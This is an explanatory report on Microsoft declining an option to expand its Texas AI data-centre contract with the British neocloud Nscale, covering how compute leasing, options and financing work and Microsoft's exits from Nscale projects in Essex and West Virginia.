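# Microsoft's refusal to expand its Texas computing contract with Nscale

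## How does a company like Microsoft rent AI computing power from a company like Nscale?

On 5 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had rejected an option to more than double its contract for AI computing power at a Texas data centre site. Nscale, a young British company that rents out AI chips, operates the site. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Microsoft rejects multibillion-dollar AI deal with UK’s Nscale, FT reports* (2026). Microsoft's existing Texas contract stays in place, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026).

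Companies train and run most AI models on GPUs, a type of chip whose market Nvidia dominates. They house the chips in data centres, which they measure by electrical power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). Microsoft, like Google and Amazon, is a hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud computing on a very large scale. Nscale is a neocloud, a newer kind of company that mainly rents out AI chips. It is still small for a hyperscaler, though it calls itself one in its press releases. According to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*, Nscale had about 25,000 chips running in August 2026, out of nearly 289,000 running or under contract.

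### Nscale's origins and owners

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency miner from Melbourne. Josh Payne, now Nscale's chief executive, founded Arkon with Nathan Townsend, and by the end of 2023 it had sites in Ohio and Norway and $110 million in new funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*. Payne wanted to use part of that money to launch an AI cloud service from the Norwegian site. Moving from mining to AI is easier than it sounds because both businesses need a lot of cheap electricity and buildings that can cool racks of hot chips.

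The founders registered Nscale in the UK on 29 May 2024 and announced a London office, in Mayfair, in September 2025. British ministers were soon praising it as a home-grown success. Computer Weekly was sceptical of that description because four of the seven directors lived in the United States and most of the data centres Nscale had built were in Norway. A reorganisation in May 2026 reversed the ownership structure, making Nscale Limited the parent of Arkon, according to Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*.

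Investors put $155 million into Nscale in December 2024 and much more later. In September 2025 Nscale (2025) announced a $1.1 billion round led by Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, with Nvidia, Dell and Nokia among the other investors. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reports that Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3% stake, which implies that the whole company was worth about $3.1 billion. In March 2026 Nscale (2026) raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion, in a round led by Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries.

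That is nearly a fivefold rise in under six months. Some of it is the money just raised, if the valuation includes it, as such figures usually do. Most of the rest probably reflects orders, because between the two rounds Nscale signed a contract with Microsoft for about 200,000 GPUs in four countries.

Aker and Nvidia have business ties to Nscale beyond their shareholdings. Aker had run a joint venture with Nscale in Norway, which the two companies agreed in March 2026 to fold into Nscale. By July an Aker company held 22.68% of Nscale, according to a US lobbying registration filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives (2026). Nvidia sells chips to Nscale. It also supports about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations, according to the prospectus for Nscale's planned stock market listing, as reported by 李 in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. Some of the money Nvidia invests in Nscale can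 therefore return to Nvidia through chip sales.

### Who pays whom, and who loses if the work is late

Ionic Digital owns the Cedarvale facility in Barstow, Texas, and has leased its full 234 MW to Nscale for ten years, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal* (2025). Rent on this kind of lease commonly starts at handover, so a landlord who finishes late loses income. After handover, Nscale owes rent whether or not it has any chips working.

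Nscale also pays for electricity and the grid connection, either directly or through its landlord. A late connection is hard to work around, and it hurts whoever has already spent money on the site. In Loughton, Essex, that was Nscale, which had bought the land. Connection delays there pushed the expected date for power into the 2030s, according to EconoTimes. AFP's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) reported that Microsoft confirmed in October 2026 that it had left the project. In some parts of the UK, a large data centre can wait seven to thirteen years for a connection, according to Todorova, an analyst writing for the investment-product company Leverage Shares.

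The next step is to obtain the chips. In October 2025, Nscale promised Microsoft about 104,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs in Texas, with service starting in phases from the third quarter of 2026 (Nscale, 2025). Nscale has to pay for the hardware before the customer pays to use it, and it acknowledges in its prospectus that deliveries could be late despite its close ties to Nvidia.

Microsoft then pays Nscale for a working service. Payment depends on the service being delivered and available, so a delay anywhere earlier in the chain mostly hurts Nscale, which still owes rent to its landlord and interest to its lenders but receives no income. Microsoft keeps its money but lacks capacity that it may have promised to its own customers. A customer can also ask for the right to end the contract. Nscale's contract with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allows termination if Nscale misses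 milestones or fails to maintain the agreed supply of computing power, 李 reported.

The end users pay Microsoft through Azure, its cloud service. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has discussed using Nscale's capacity at Narvik in Norway this way, according to Parameter. It would rent from Microsoft instead of contracting with Nscale directly, and the spending would fall within the $250 billion that OpenAI has committed to Azure. Once the chips are running, the main risk moves to Microsoft, which owes Nscale the rent even if there are too few users. Some users bypass the hyperscaler, as Anthropic did.

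### Why a company with its own data centres rents

By November 2025 Microsoft had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds, about $23 billion of it to Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). Bloomberg attributed the spending to a race to find enough computing capacity. A new data centre can take years because it needs land, permits, a building and a grid connection. A customer can get capacity sooner by renting from a neocloud that already controls a site with power. In October 2025, for example, Nscale planned to start installing about 12,600 GPUs at an existing data centre in Sines, Portugal, in the first quarter of 2026, less than six months after the announcement.

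Renting also lets a company spread its payments over the contract instead of paying the capital expenditure (the cost of buildings, chips and power equipment) at the start. But the rent has to cover the neocloud's profit and its borrowing costs, which are higher than Microsoft's, so a hyperscaler that could build in time would usually get its computing power more cheaply by building. In return, the tenant can leave the neocloud with the ageing chips when the contract ends.

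However, rented capacity varies, so a hyperscaler can turn some down even when it needs more. Microsoft reportedly also tried to lease capacity from Oracle, a rival in cloud computing. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s talks to lease Oracle cloud capacity have collapsed, report says* attributes the failure to a US government security standard that Oracle's public cloud did not meet.

### What each kind of contract binds the parties to

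The least binding document in these deals is usually the letter of intent, which states that two parties plan a deal but usually doesn't commit either of them to the main commercial terms. In March 2026, Nscale announced one with Microsoft for up to 1.35 GW at a planned campus in West Virginia. Five months later, Nscale had committed the first building there, with 460 MW, to Anthropic for about $45 billion. Microsoft and Google had both been in talks to rent capacity at the campus, according to *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026).

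An option is firmer, but it binds only the seller. The customer may buy more on terms agreed earlier, and the seller must deliver if the customer chooses to buy. Nscale's 2025 announcement of the Texas contract originally said that Microsoft held an option on a further 700 MW, but on the day of the Financial Times report, Nscale withdrew that sentence as incorrect.

Large customers tend to agree general terms once, in a master contract, and then place a firm order for each delivery by signing a statement of work, which specifies what the supplier will provide, where, when and at what price. Microsoft signed several statements of work with Nscale between September 2025 and April 2026.

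Nscale describes its long-term contracts as take-or-pay, which means that the customer pays for the capacity Nscale makes available, whether or not it uses any. If Microsoft overestimated its demand, it would still owe the rent. Take-or-pay does not protect Nscale if it delivers late, because the customer owes payment only for capacity that is available.

An anchor customer is the large tenant whose commitment makes it possible to finance a data centre. The term describes the tenant's role more than its contract. OpenAI was to be the anchor customer for Nscale and Aker's first big Norwegian project, but it withdrew in April 2026 and Microsoft took over the capacity.

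### An option in numbers

Suppose a hyperscaler signs a five-year take-or-pay contract for 100 MW at $10 million per megawatt per year. It has committed to paying $1 billion a year, or $5 billion in total. (All figures in this example are invented.) The contract also includes an option on another 100 MW at the same price, which the hyperscaler must take up or decline within 18 months.

If the market price has risen to $12 million by then, the second 100 MW would cost $6 billion elsewhere. The hyperscaler can rent it for $5 billion, so the option is worth $1 billion. If the price has fallen to $8 million, the hyperscaler declines and can rent the same amount from a competitor for $4 billion. If it had committed to all 200 MW at the start, it would be paying $1 billion more than the market price for the second 100 MW.

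The option leaves the neocloud with the loss if prices fall but not the gain if they rise. The neocloud also has to hold land and grid capacity for 18 months without promising them to anyone else, which would cost $45 million at, say, $30 million a year. A seller accepts such terms in return for a fee, because the option helped win the first contract, or because a famous customer's name beside a planned second phase impresses investors.

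If the hyperscaler declines, the contract for the first 100 MW continues unchanged, and the neocloud is still due its $5 billion. The hyperscaler owes nothing for the second 100 MW, which the neocloud can offer to other customers at the market price. At $12 million per megawatt a year, a new tenant would bring in $6 billion, $1 billion more than the hyperscaler would have paid. At $8 million, the neocloud would get $4 billion, less $800 million for each year without a tenant.

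So a refusal can leave the seller richer or poorer, and it does not prove that prices have fallen. A customer may turn down a cheap option because its own buildings will provide enough capacity, the site does not suit it, or it wants to spend the money on something else.

### Why lenders care who the customer is

A neocloud's largest expense comes before its income. Suppose the equipment for the first 100 MW costs $3.5 billion and the neocloud has $700 million, so it must borrow the other $2.8 billion. If the contract brings in $1 billion a year and rent, power and staff cost $250 million, $750 million is left for the lender. Repaying the loan in five equal yearly instalments takes about $720 million a year at 9% interest, which the project can just afford. At 12%, the instalment rises to about $777 million, leaving the project about $27 million short each year.

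A lender drops its rate from 12% to 9% largely because of who the customer is. The neocloud may be two years old and losing money, but if Microsoft is paying the rent, the lender is relying in good part on Microsoft's ability to pay. The chips alone are weaker security. A lender that seizes them after a default has to sell used hardware while newer generations keep arriving, and Todorova warns that older GPUs may lose value faster than lenders assumed.

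In February 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion delayed draw term loan, which it can take out in stages as it needs the money. The loan is secured by GPUs, and funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx led the lending. It helps pay for chips going to Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK for customers who have already signed contracts, with some money left over for projects still in the pipeline. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* distinguishes this loan from Nscale's other debt, which includes a financing tied to the Narvik data centre and a revolving credit facility that the company can draw on for general needs.

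A customer with strong credit protects the lender against unpaid bills but not against construction delays, because Microsoft owes nothing for capacity that Nscale has not delivered. Even a very large contract may therefore not bring in a loan at once. Nscale's agreements with Anthropic are worth up to $44.6 billion, but no one had yet committed the money to build for them when Nscale filed its prospectus in September 2026, Rijo reports. Capacity under an option gives a lender even less security, since no customer owes anything for it. If the customer declines the option, the neocloud has to find another tenant, preferably with equally good credit, before it can borrow against that capacity on similar terms.

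## What did Microsoft turn down in Texas?

Microsoft turned down the right to rent more computing power from Nscale at a former bitcoin mine in West Texas. The extra capacity could have started in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and the site still lacks the electricity for it. Microsoft's contract for the first phase, about 240 MW, continues. It is harder to establish how much more Microsoft could have taken, because Nscale has withdrawn the figure it published in 2025 and press accounts disagree.

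### The October 2025 agreement

Nscale announced the Texas contract on 15 October 2025. It was Nscale's fourth agreement with Microsoft in two months, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). Texas, with 104,000 GPUs, was the largest of the four sites that Nscale was to equip for Microsoft, ahead of Narvik in Norway (about 52,000), Loughton in Essex (about 23,000) and Sines in Portugal (about 12,600). The total is about 191,600, which Nscale rounded up to about 200,000.

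The Energy Mag reported at the time that Nscale would install the Texas chips over 12 to 18 months, so the work would finish between October 2026 and April 2027.

Nscale originally announced that Microsoft held "an option on a second phase of 700MW starting in late 2027", according to the text printed in the trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres. In the same sentence, Nscale wrote that it planned to expand to 1.2 GW over time. Nscale corrected the announcement on 5 November 2026, removing the option and writing instead that the Texas campus has "the potential to scale up to 700MW". It did not explain which part of the old sentence was wrong.

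### The site at Barstow

Ionic Digital, Nscale's landlord at Barstow, started in January 2024, when it took over the mining business of Celsius, a bankrupt cryptocurrency lender. It stopped mining bitcoin at Barstow in December 2025 and removed its machines to make room for Nscale. Ionic Digital's *Form S-1* (2026), the disclosure document it filed in June for its own stock market listing, gives the most detailed public account of what the site can supply.

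Nscale leases all 234 MW that the site can draw today, which is presumably the capacity it rounds to 240 MW. The lease runs for 126 months, until January 2037, although Ionic's law firm, Davis Polk, rounds it to ten years in *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale*. Nscale will pay about $1.95 billion in rent, an average of about $15.5 million a month. The lease is triple-net, meaning that Nscale also pays the taxes, insurance and maintenance. Nvidia's guarantee of about $860 million covers rent at this site during the first five years, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*.

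Ionic wants to raise the site's supply to 700 MW by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Nscale agreed to lease the next 89 MW as soon as Ionic can supply it, at the same price per megawatt, which would bring the total rent to about $2.6 billion. Nscale has a right of first refusal on the remaining 377 MW, according to Quartr's *Ionic Digital (IOND) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026). Such a right normally means that Ionic must offer the capacity to Nscale before leasing it to anyone else, though Nscale does not have to take it.

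Ionic does not have this power yet. It needs approval from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, and two utility projects near the site have to be finished first. By August 2026, Ionic had signed a construction contract and ordered the transformers, which take a long time to arrive, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Revenue Rises 31% as AI Leasing Replaces Bitcoin Mining*. It expects to spend only about $64 million of its own money on the full expansion, because Nscale is responsible for construction on the land it leases. The lease does not oblige Ionic to provide more than 234 MW, and Ionic owes no penalty if the extra 89 MW never arrives.

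This limited what Nscale could offer Microsoft. Ionic Digital says Microsoft's option covered additional power at the site "if it becomes available", starting in the second half of 2027. Nscale could hardly have made a firmer promise, since its own landlord hadn't promised it that power. Even if Microsoft had accepted, it would have had to wait for ERCOT.

### Is the first phase running?

The first phase is at most partly in service. At the end of August 2026, two months into the quarter in which service was to begin, Nscale had five working data centres with a combined capacity of 55 MW. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian report, takes that figure from Nscale's first prospectus. Any capacity then running in Texas was therefore a small part of the planned 240 MW.

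On 31 August Nscale (2026) also announced a loan of up to $1.85 billion for the Texas site. It said the money "will fund" the installation of GPUs and the equipment around them, so much of the hardware had apparently not yet been installed, although rent had started on 1 August.

By mid-November, a newer prospectus listed seven working sites and about 50,000 working GPUs, twice as many GPUs as in August. ServerNews does not name the two new sites, and Barstow may be one of them. Even if all 25,000 additional GPUs were there, they would be less than a quarter of the 104,000 that Nscale promised Microsoft. Partial service in November would fit the 12-to-18-month timetable. If nothing was running by the end of September, Nscale missed its announced start.

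Nscale's August loan is also for equipment beyond the first phase. The equipment draws about 275 MW, more than the site's present supply, so Nscale must be counting on at least some of the extra 89 MW. Some of it is from Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the GB300s in Microsoft's 2025 contract. If the 89 MW arrives, Nscale has to rent it out, to Microsoft or to another customer.

### How good is the evidence for the refusal?

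Everything known about the refusal itself comes from unnamed sources in press reports. Reuters relayed the Financial Times story early on 5 November in a two-sentence notice, which said Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

Later that day Reuters cited a single source of its own, who asked for anonymity because the matter was confidential. Two accounts of this fuller story agree, one from the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*微软(MSFT.US)放弃Nscale数百亿美元潜在扩容订单*, 2026) and one from the Russian-language site ServerNews (*Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale*, 2026). According to this person, Microsoft had decided months earlier, before Nscale filed for its IPO in September, and the existing Texas contract was unaffected. The decision also did not change the contract total of about $103 billion in Nscale's prospectus, and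 Nscale was already discussing the spare Texas capacity with several large customers.

So Reuters did more than repeat the Financial Times, though its source could be one of the people who had spoken to the newspaper. Every detail this person added would reassure someone thinking of buying Nscale shares. The details may still be true, but they suggest the source wanted the listing to go well.

Parts of the account can be checked against documents. Nscale's prospectus values its statements of work with Microsoft at up to $43.8 billion, which EconoTimes notes excludes optional extensions. If Nscale never counted the option, losing it would not change the total. However, "extensions" could mean extra years instead of extra megawatts, and the Russian and Chinese versions translate the word differently. The August loan is also consistent with the Texas project going ahead. If the source is right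 about the timing, the lenders committed up to $1.85 billion to the site after Microsoft had decided not to expand there, though they may not have known about the decision.

The date of Microsoft's decision is less certain. In its filing of 29 June 2026, Ionic Digital still described Microsoft's option as existing. Microsoft may have decided in July, which would only just be "months" before September. It could also have decided earlier without Ionic knowing, since Ionic was not a party to the contract between Microsoft and Nscale, and an option can formally stay open after the customer has lost interest in it.

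Neither company answered Reuters' requests for comment, which reached them outside business hours, according to 金融界. The closest thing to a statement on the record is Nscale's correction of its old announcement, which does not mention the refusal. Microsoft probably did have an option, although the correction, read literally, could mean that it never did. Ionic disclosed the option in a filing it is legally answerable for, and both the Financial Times and Reuters' source described a choice that Microsoft had made. A more natural reading of the correction is that Nscale had got the size or terms of the option wrong in 2025, and saw no reason to describe it correctly once Microsoft had declined it. Until the correction, Nscale's website still told anyone considering the IPO that Microsoft held an option on 700 MW.

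There is good evidence that Microsoft declined to expand the contract. The Financial Times had more than one source, Reuters then found a source who confirmed it, and Nscale edited its own account within hours.

Microsoft declined an option to expand its contract with Nscale, a British company, at a data centre in Texas, and broke no agreement by doing so. The headlines were less precise than the reporting. Reuters' headline had Microsoft rejecting a "multibillion-dollar AI deal with UK's Nscale", which a hurried reader could take to mean that Microsoft had broken off an agreed deal, or that the data centre was in Britain. The confusion is understandable, since Microsoft had left a British project, in Essex, only weeks earlier.

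### How many megawatts?

Reuters' notice describes the refused option only as one to "more than double" the existing contract, and the fuller accounts of Reuters' later story give no megawatt figure either. The 700 MW figure in some of the coverage comes from a different source. EconoTimes, for instance, wrote that Microsoft had declined "an optional 700-megawatt addition", and cited Nscale's October 2025 announcement for the plan. Nscale withdrew the sentence in that announcement that described the plan.

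An extra 700 MW also fits the description "more than double" badly, since it would have expanded the contract from 240 MW to 940 MW, nearly four times its original size. That would exceed the 700 MW total Ionic is aiming for at the site.

The numbers make more sense if 700 MW was the total all along. Microsoft could then have added at most about 460 MW, which would have brought the contract to 2.9 times its original size. This would also explain why Nscale's correction kept the 700 MW figure but changed it from the amount added to the maximum total. "More than double" would still understate the growth, but by less.

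Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, gives a third figure in *Microsoft Scraps Plans to Expand Texas Data Center Project* (2026). It reports that the option would have added about 260 MW, taking the site from about 240 MW to roughly 500 MW. That is 2.1 times the original size, which matches "more than double" best. Sputnik attributes its story to a newspaper it does not name, so the figure may come from the Financial Times itself. But Sputnik is a poor source to rely on alone. It also presents the decision as following the Democratic victory in the Texas governor's election on 3 November, whereas Reuters' source put the decision months before the vote.

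"More than double" could refer to the number of chips or to the payments rather than to megawatts, and neither has to grow in proportion to power. Newer chips may draw more electricity per GPU and cost more per megawatt.

If the phrase does refer to power, doubling the contract would take at least another 234 MW. Nscale has a firm agreement with Ionic for only 89 MW of new power, so at least 145 MW would have had to come from the part of the expansion on which Nscale has only a right of first refusal. On any of these figures, Microsoft was turning down capacity that Nscale had not yet leased and that Ionic had not yet obtained from the grid.

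### What would the expansion have been worth?

The Financial Times estimated that the option could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to EconoTimes. Neither company has published a price for it. The price of the first phase, which is also an estimate, allows a rough check.

Press reports in October 2025 valued Microsoft's contracts with Nscale at up to $14 billion or up to $24 billion, depending on which sites they counted. The lower figure is for the chips in Texas and Portugal, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Miner Ionic Digital Files Confidential S-1 for US IPO* (2025). The higher figure covers all four sites, including Texas and Portugal, according to Techzine's *Nscale signs mega contract with Microsoft for AI data centers*, which cites CNBC and the Financial Times.

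Texas and Portugal have 116,600 GPUs between them, so $14 billion is about $120,000 per GPU over the life of the contract. If the price is the same in both places, the 104,000 GPUs in Texas account for about $12.5 billion, or about $52 million for each of the 240 MW. At that rate, another 700 MW would bring in about $36 billion.

Dividing the $14 billion total by the number of GPUs mostly recovers the Financial Times' own assumption, because the newspaper estimated that total from the price per GPU in comparable contracts, according to National Technology News' *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips*. Bloomberg's figure of about $23 billion for all four sites is a better test, because it came from people who knew the deal. It works out to about $115,000 per GPU for 200,000 GPUs, or $120,000 for the 191,600 that Nscale listed by site. The price per GPU therefore looks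 about right for October 2025.

The Texas price per megawatt may be too low for an expansion starting in late 2027. The best comparison is Nscale's August 2026 contract with Anthropic for 460 MW in West Virginia. ServerNews puts that contract at $44.6 billion, or about $97 million per megawatt, nearly twice the Texas figure. Prices may have risen, but the gap could also come from newer chips, a longer contract or a different way of counting megawatts. The table applies both prices to each possible size of the option.

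| Power added | Contract afterwards, compared with 240 MW | Value at $52 million per MW | Value at $97 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 MW | 2.1 times | $14 billion | $25 billion |
| 460 MW | 2.9 times | $24 billion | $45 billion |
| 700 MW | 3.9 times | $36 billion | $68 billion |

The reported value of "tens of billions" does little to narrow down the size of the option, because it fits nearly every combination of capacity and price. The exception is 260 MW at the 2025 price, which comes to $14 billion. Even 260 MW would have reached $20 billion at about $77 million per megawatt, roughly 50% more than in the first phase but well below what Anthropic agreed to pay.

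All these amounts are revenue over several years, before costs. Nscale would first have had to buy the chips, which cost far more than its rent to Ionic (about $8 million per megawatt over ten and a half years). Nscale has not lost the whole sum, since it had not yet bought equipment for most of this capacity and can offer the power to other customers if Ionic obtains it.

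## Which other Nscale projects has Microsoft left, and which has it kept?

Besides the Texas option, Microsoft has given up two Nscale projects, a data centre at Loughton in Essex and a campus in Mason County, West Virginia. The West Virginia plan was 27 times larger, but Loughton got most of the attention because British ministers had promoted it. Microsoft has kept its contracts at Narvik in Norway and Sines in Portugal, and it expanded the Narvik contract in April 2026.

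### Loughton: from flagship to 2030s

Nscale (2025) announced the Loughton deal on 16 September 2025, just before President Trump's state visit to Britain. The site was to receive 23,040 GB300 GPUs in the first quarter of 2027 and run Microsoft's Azure services for British customers. It would start at 50 MW and could grow to 90 MW. Nscale called it the UK's largest AI supercomputer and pledged £2 billion to build and open it. Microsoft counted the supercomputer towards the $30 billion it promised to invest in the UK between 2025 and 2028.

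Nscale planned to put its Loughton data centre in an old scaffolding warehouse. Loughton Town Council asked for evidence that the project would not strain the local grid or raise electricity bills, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears*. Local planning officers and residents also objected. The investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the council to express the government's strong support, according to BTW Media's *Nscale and Microsoft £22bn AI project delayed to 2027 after redesign*. Nscale had planning permission by July 2026.

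By then, the opening date had already moved from late 2026 to 2027. Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) attributes the change to planning delays, while Eastern Eye and BTW Media attribute it to a redesign for newer, more powerful chips. Both explanations may be true. This first delay probably had little effect on Microsoft, because Nscale had never promised the GPUs before early 2027.

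The electricity was a bigger problem. Nscale had expected a grid connection by the end of 2026, but in July it emerged that the 90 MW supply would not be ready even for the 2027 opening. *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that Nscale was discussing a stopgap with Bloom Energy, a Californian fuel cell maker. Bloom's cells turn natural gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, though they still emit carbon dioxide. Three months later the grid connection had slipped to the 2030s, and Nscale was still "exploring" other sources of power.

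### What delayed the connection

Nscale blames a "London-wide grid issue", and the Greater London Authority's findings partly support that description. The Authority reports waits of up to 13 years, compared with 3 to 7 years in other European markets. It finds that transmission capacity is short particularly in West London, whereas Loughton is north-east of the city. But it also finds that the bottlenecks are pushing developers towards the outer boroughs, where they often need long-distance connections, so the problem can spread beyond West London.

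Much of the delay comes from the queue for grid connections. Developers held connection offers for 41 GW of electricity demand in November 2024 and 125 GW in June 2025. Data centres accounted for at least 80 GW of the later figure, according to Ofgem, the energy regulator, as cited in Ingham (2026), *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the country's existing data centre capacity was about 1.6 GW. Data centre demand in the queue is therefore about fifty times existing capacity. The same witness gave Loughton as an example of the difficulty of getting connected.

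Developers will never build many of the queued projects. Some investors hold a place hoping to sell a site with an early connection date, while companies that have land, permission and a customer wait in the same queue. In July 2026 Ofgem proposed charging large data centre projects between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. It would refund the fee once the project is connected, but a developer that left the queue early would lose it.

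The fee for Loughton's 90 MW would be between £21 million and £64 million. A company spending £2 billion on a data centre could probably pay that, while a speculator who owns only land might give up its place. But the consultation closed only on 16 September, so even if the fee works, it came too late to keep Microsoft.

### Microsoft's exit and Nscale's reply

The Telegraph reported on 18 October 2026 that Microsoft had pulled out of Nscale's UK data centre. The newspaper gave no reason, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). Microsoft confirmed the exit the next day, telling AFP that "this decision relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale.

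Nscale replied that it was still committed to Loughton and was also looking at other British sites. It said the grid problem did not affect its other contracts, and described its relationship with Microsoft as "strong and long-term".

Neither company said outright that the grid delay caused the exit, but Nscale linked the two in its reply, and the delay would give a tenant reason to leave. Microsoft wanted GB300 chips in early 2027. By the 2030s those chips will be several generations old, and a tenant that needs capacity now gains little from waiting.

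Microsoft's "single site" was accurate about Loughton but gave an incomplete picture of its dealings with Nscale. By then it had reportedly walked away from the West Virginia project and, if Reuters' source is right about the timing, had also turned down the Texas expansion.

### Was Loughton a "minor contract"?

Aker's chief executive called it one, Tech.eu reported on 4 November 2026. Aker is hardly a neutral judge, because it is one of Nscale's largest shareholders and a stock market listing is ahead. An unnamed person had already told AFP that Loughton was only a small part of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale.

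The numbers mostly support the description. Loughton's 23,040 GPUs were 12% of the roughly 191,600 that Nscale had agreed to supply to Microsoft by October 2025. At about $120,000 per GPU, the price in Microsoft's other 2025 contracts, Loughton would have brought in about $2.8 billion, or about 6% of the $43.8 billion at which Nscale's prospectus values its Microsoft agreements.

The Loughton contract was minor relative to Nscale's order book but not to its present business, because most of that $43.8 billion is for services Nscale has yet to deliver. Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million. If the Loughton contract had run for five years, it would have paid about $550 million a year, nearly twice Nscale's current annualized revenue. It was also nearly twice the size of Microsoft's Sines contract, which Nscale still lists among its achievements.

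Nscale also keeps the site and the building plans. Without Microsoft, it needs another tenant willing to wait for grid power or pay for power generated on site.

### What the exit means for British AI policy

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had called Loughton the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", though "sovereign" was a loose description of a building whose main tenant would be an American cloud company. Loughton was the largest project with a firm customer in the British programme that Nscale announced in September 2025.

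That programme was for up to 58,640 GPUs. Microsoft was to use 23,040 at Loughton, and OpenAI had agreed to explore taking up to 31,000 at several sites under a project called Stargate UK. The remaining 4,600 were for a cloud service run with Nvidia. OpenAI paused its part in April 2026, citing high energy costs and regulation. National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* says OpenAI also wanted predictable copyright rules. Microsoft and OpenAI together accounted for 92% of the planned chips, so little of the original plan still has its intended customer, though OpenAI's share was never a firm order.

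Loughton's 50 MW would have supplied less than 1% of the 6 GW of AI-capable data centres that the government wants by 2030, a target that Computer Weekly judged out of reach at the current pace. Microsoft can probably still honour its $30 billion pledge, because Loughton would have used perhaps a tenth of the money and Microsoft has been finishing its own data centres in Acton, West London, and Newport, South Wales.

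The exit is more damaging as a test of what the government can deliver. When Microsoft made its pledge, it wrote that its ability to invest depended "in no small measure" on the government's work to reform planning and increase electricity capacity. At Loughton, ministers backed the planning application and Nscale got its permission, but the project stalled for lack of transmission lines, the part that takes longest to fix.

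Three weeks after Microsoft's exit, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) reported that Britain's growth minister said data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" projects. This statement of general policy does not give Loughton an earlier connection.

Developers may not wait for grid power. More than 100 British projects were considering gas generation by July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*. If many of them go ahead, Britain will get its data centres sooner, but its 2030 clean-power target will be harder to reach. One forecaster already expects Britain to fall short, with about 83% clean electricity instead of 95%.

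### Mason County, West Virginia

Nscale calls its West Virginia site the Monarch Compute Campus. In March 2026, it announced a letter of intent for Microsoft to take all 1.35 GW of the first phase, according to Schulz, a reporter for West Virginia's public broadcaster. The developers have said the campus could eventually reach 8 GW.

Microsoft would have paid more than $130 billion for 1.35 GW at the price per megawatt that Anthropic later agreed to pay there, about three times the value of everything Microsoft has signed with Nscale. The letter was therefore by far the largest of the two companies' agreements, though also the least binding.

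Capelouto reported Microsoft's withdrawal on the news site Semafor on 28 August 2026, citing a single unnamed person who said Microsoft "walked away over the summer" during a review of its data centre portfolio and its share of on-site power generation. Microsoft declined to comment. The mention of on-site power fits the Monarch campus, where roughly 1,000 Caterpillar gas generators are to supply all the electricity, according to The Information.

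Google also passed on the capacity, because of an internal review of its computing needs and capital spending, according to the same person. Google was still short of computing power at the time, as its executives had said on an earnings call in July.

Anthropic's 460 MW fills the first of three planned buildings and is about a third of the first phase. Aker disclosed the contract in a regulatory announcement without naming the customer, and Reuters then identified Anthropic through a source, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. The contract supports Semafor's weakly sourced story that Microsoft left, because Nscale could not have sold a third of the capacity to Anthropic if Microsoft had still been taking all of it. Only one person is known to have described why Microsoft left.

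The Anthropic contract alone does not rule out Microsoft renting one of the other two buildings, which total about 890 MW, but Semafor's account does, unless Microsoft has since changed its mind. In October 2026 Nscale was discussing a second deal with Anthropic, also worth about $45 billion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026). If that deal is for Monarch at a similar price, it would fill roughly one more building.

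Dina's October article still listed the letter of intent among Microsoft's agreements with Nscale. The letter existed, but by then investors could learn nothing from it about future income.

### Narvik, Norway

In July 2025, Nscale and Aker announced their original project for OpenAI, Stargate Norway, which was to have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Two months later, their joint venture signed a contract with Microsoft for about 52,000 GB300 GPUs at Narvik, in northern Norway. The Financial Times put the contract's value at $6.2 billion, according to National Technology News, which is about $119,000 per GPU.

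On 14 April 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would expand its Narvik contract. OpenAI gave up its planned capacity in Norway the same month. The expansion adds more than 30,000 GPUs of the newer Rubin generation at the 230 MW campus, for delivery in 2027. Jon Tinter, a Microsoft executive, said in the announcement that demand was growing across Europe. The Narvik expansion is the only one at an Nscale site that Microsoft is known to have agreed to in 2026.

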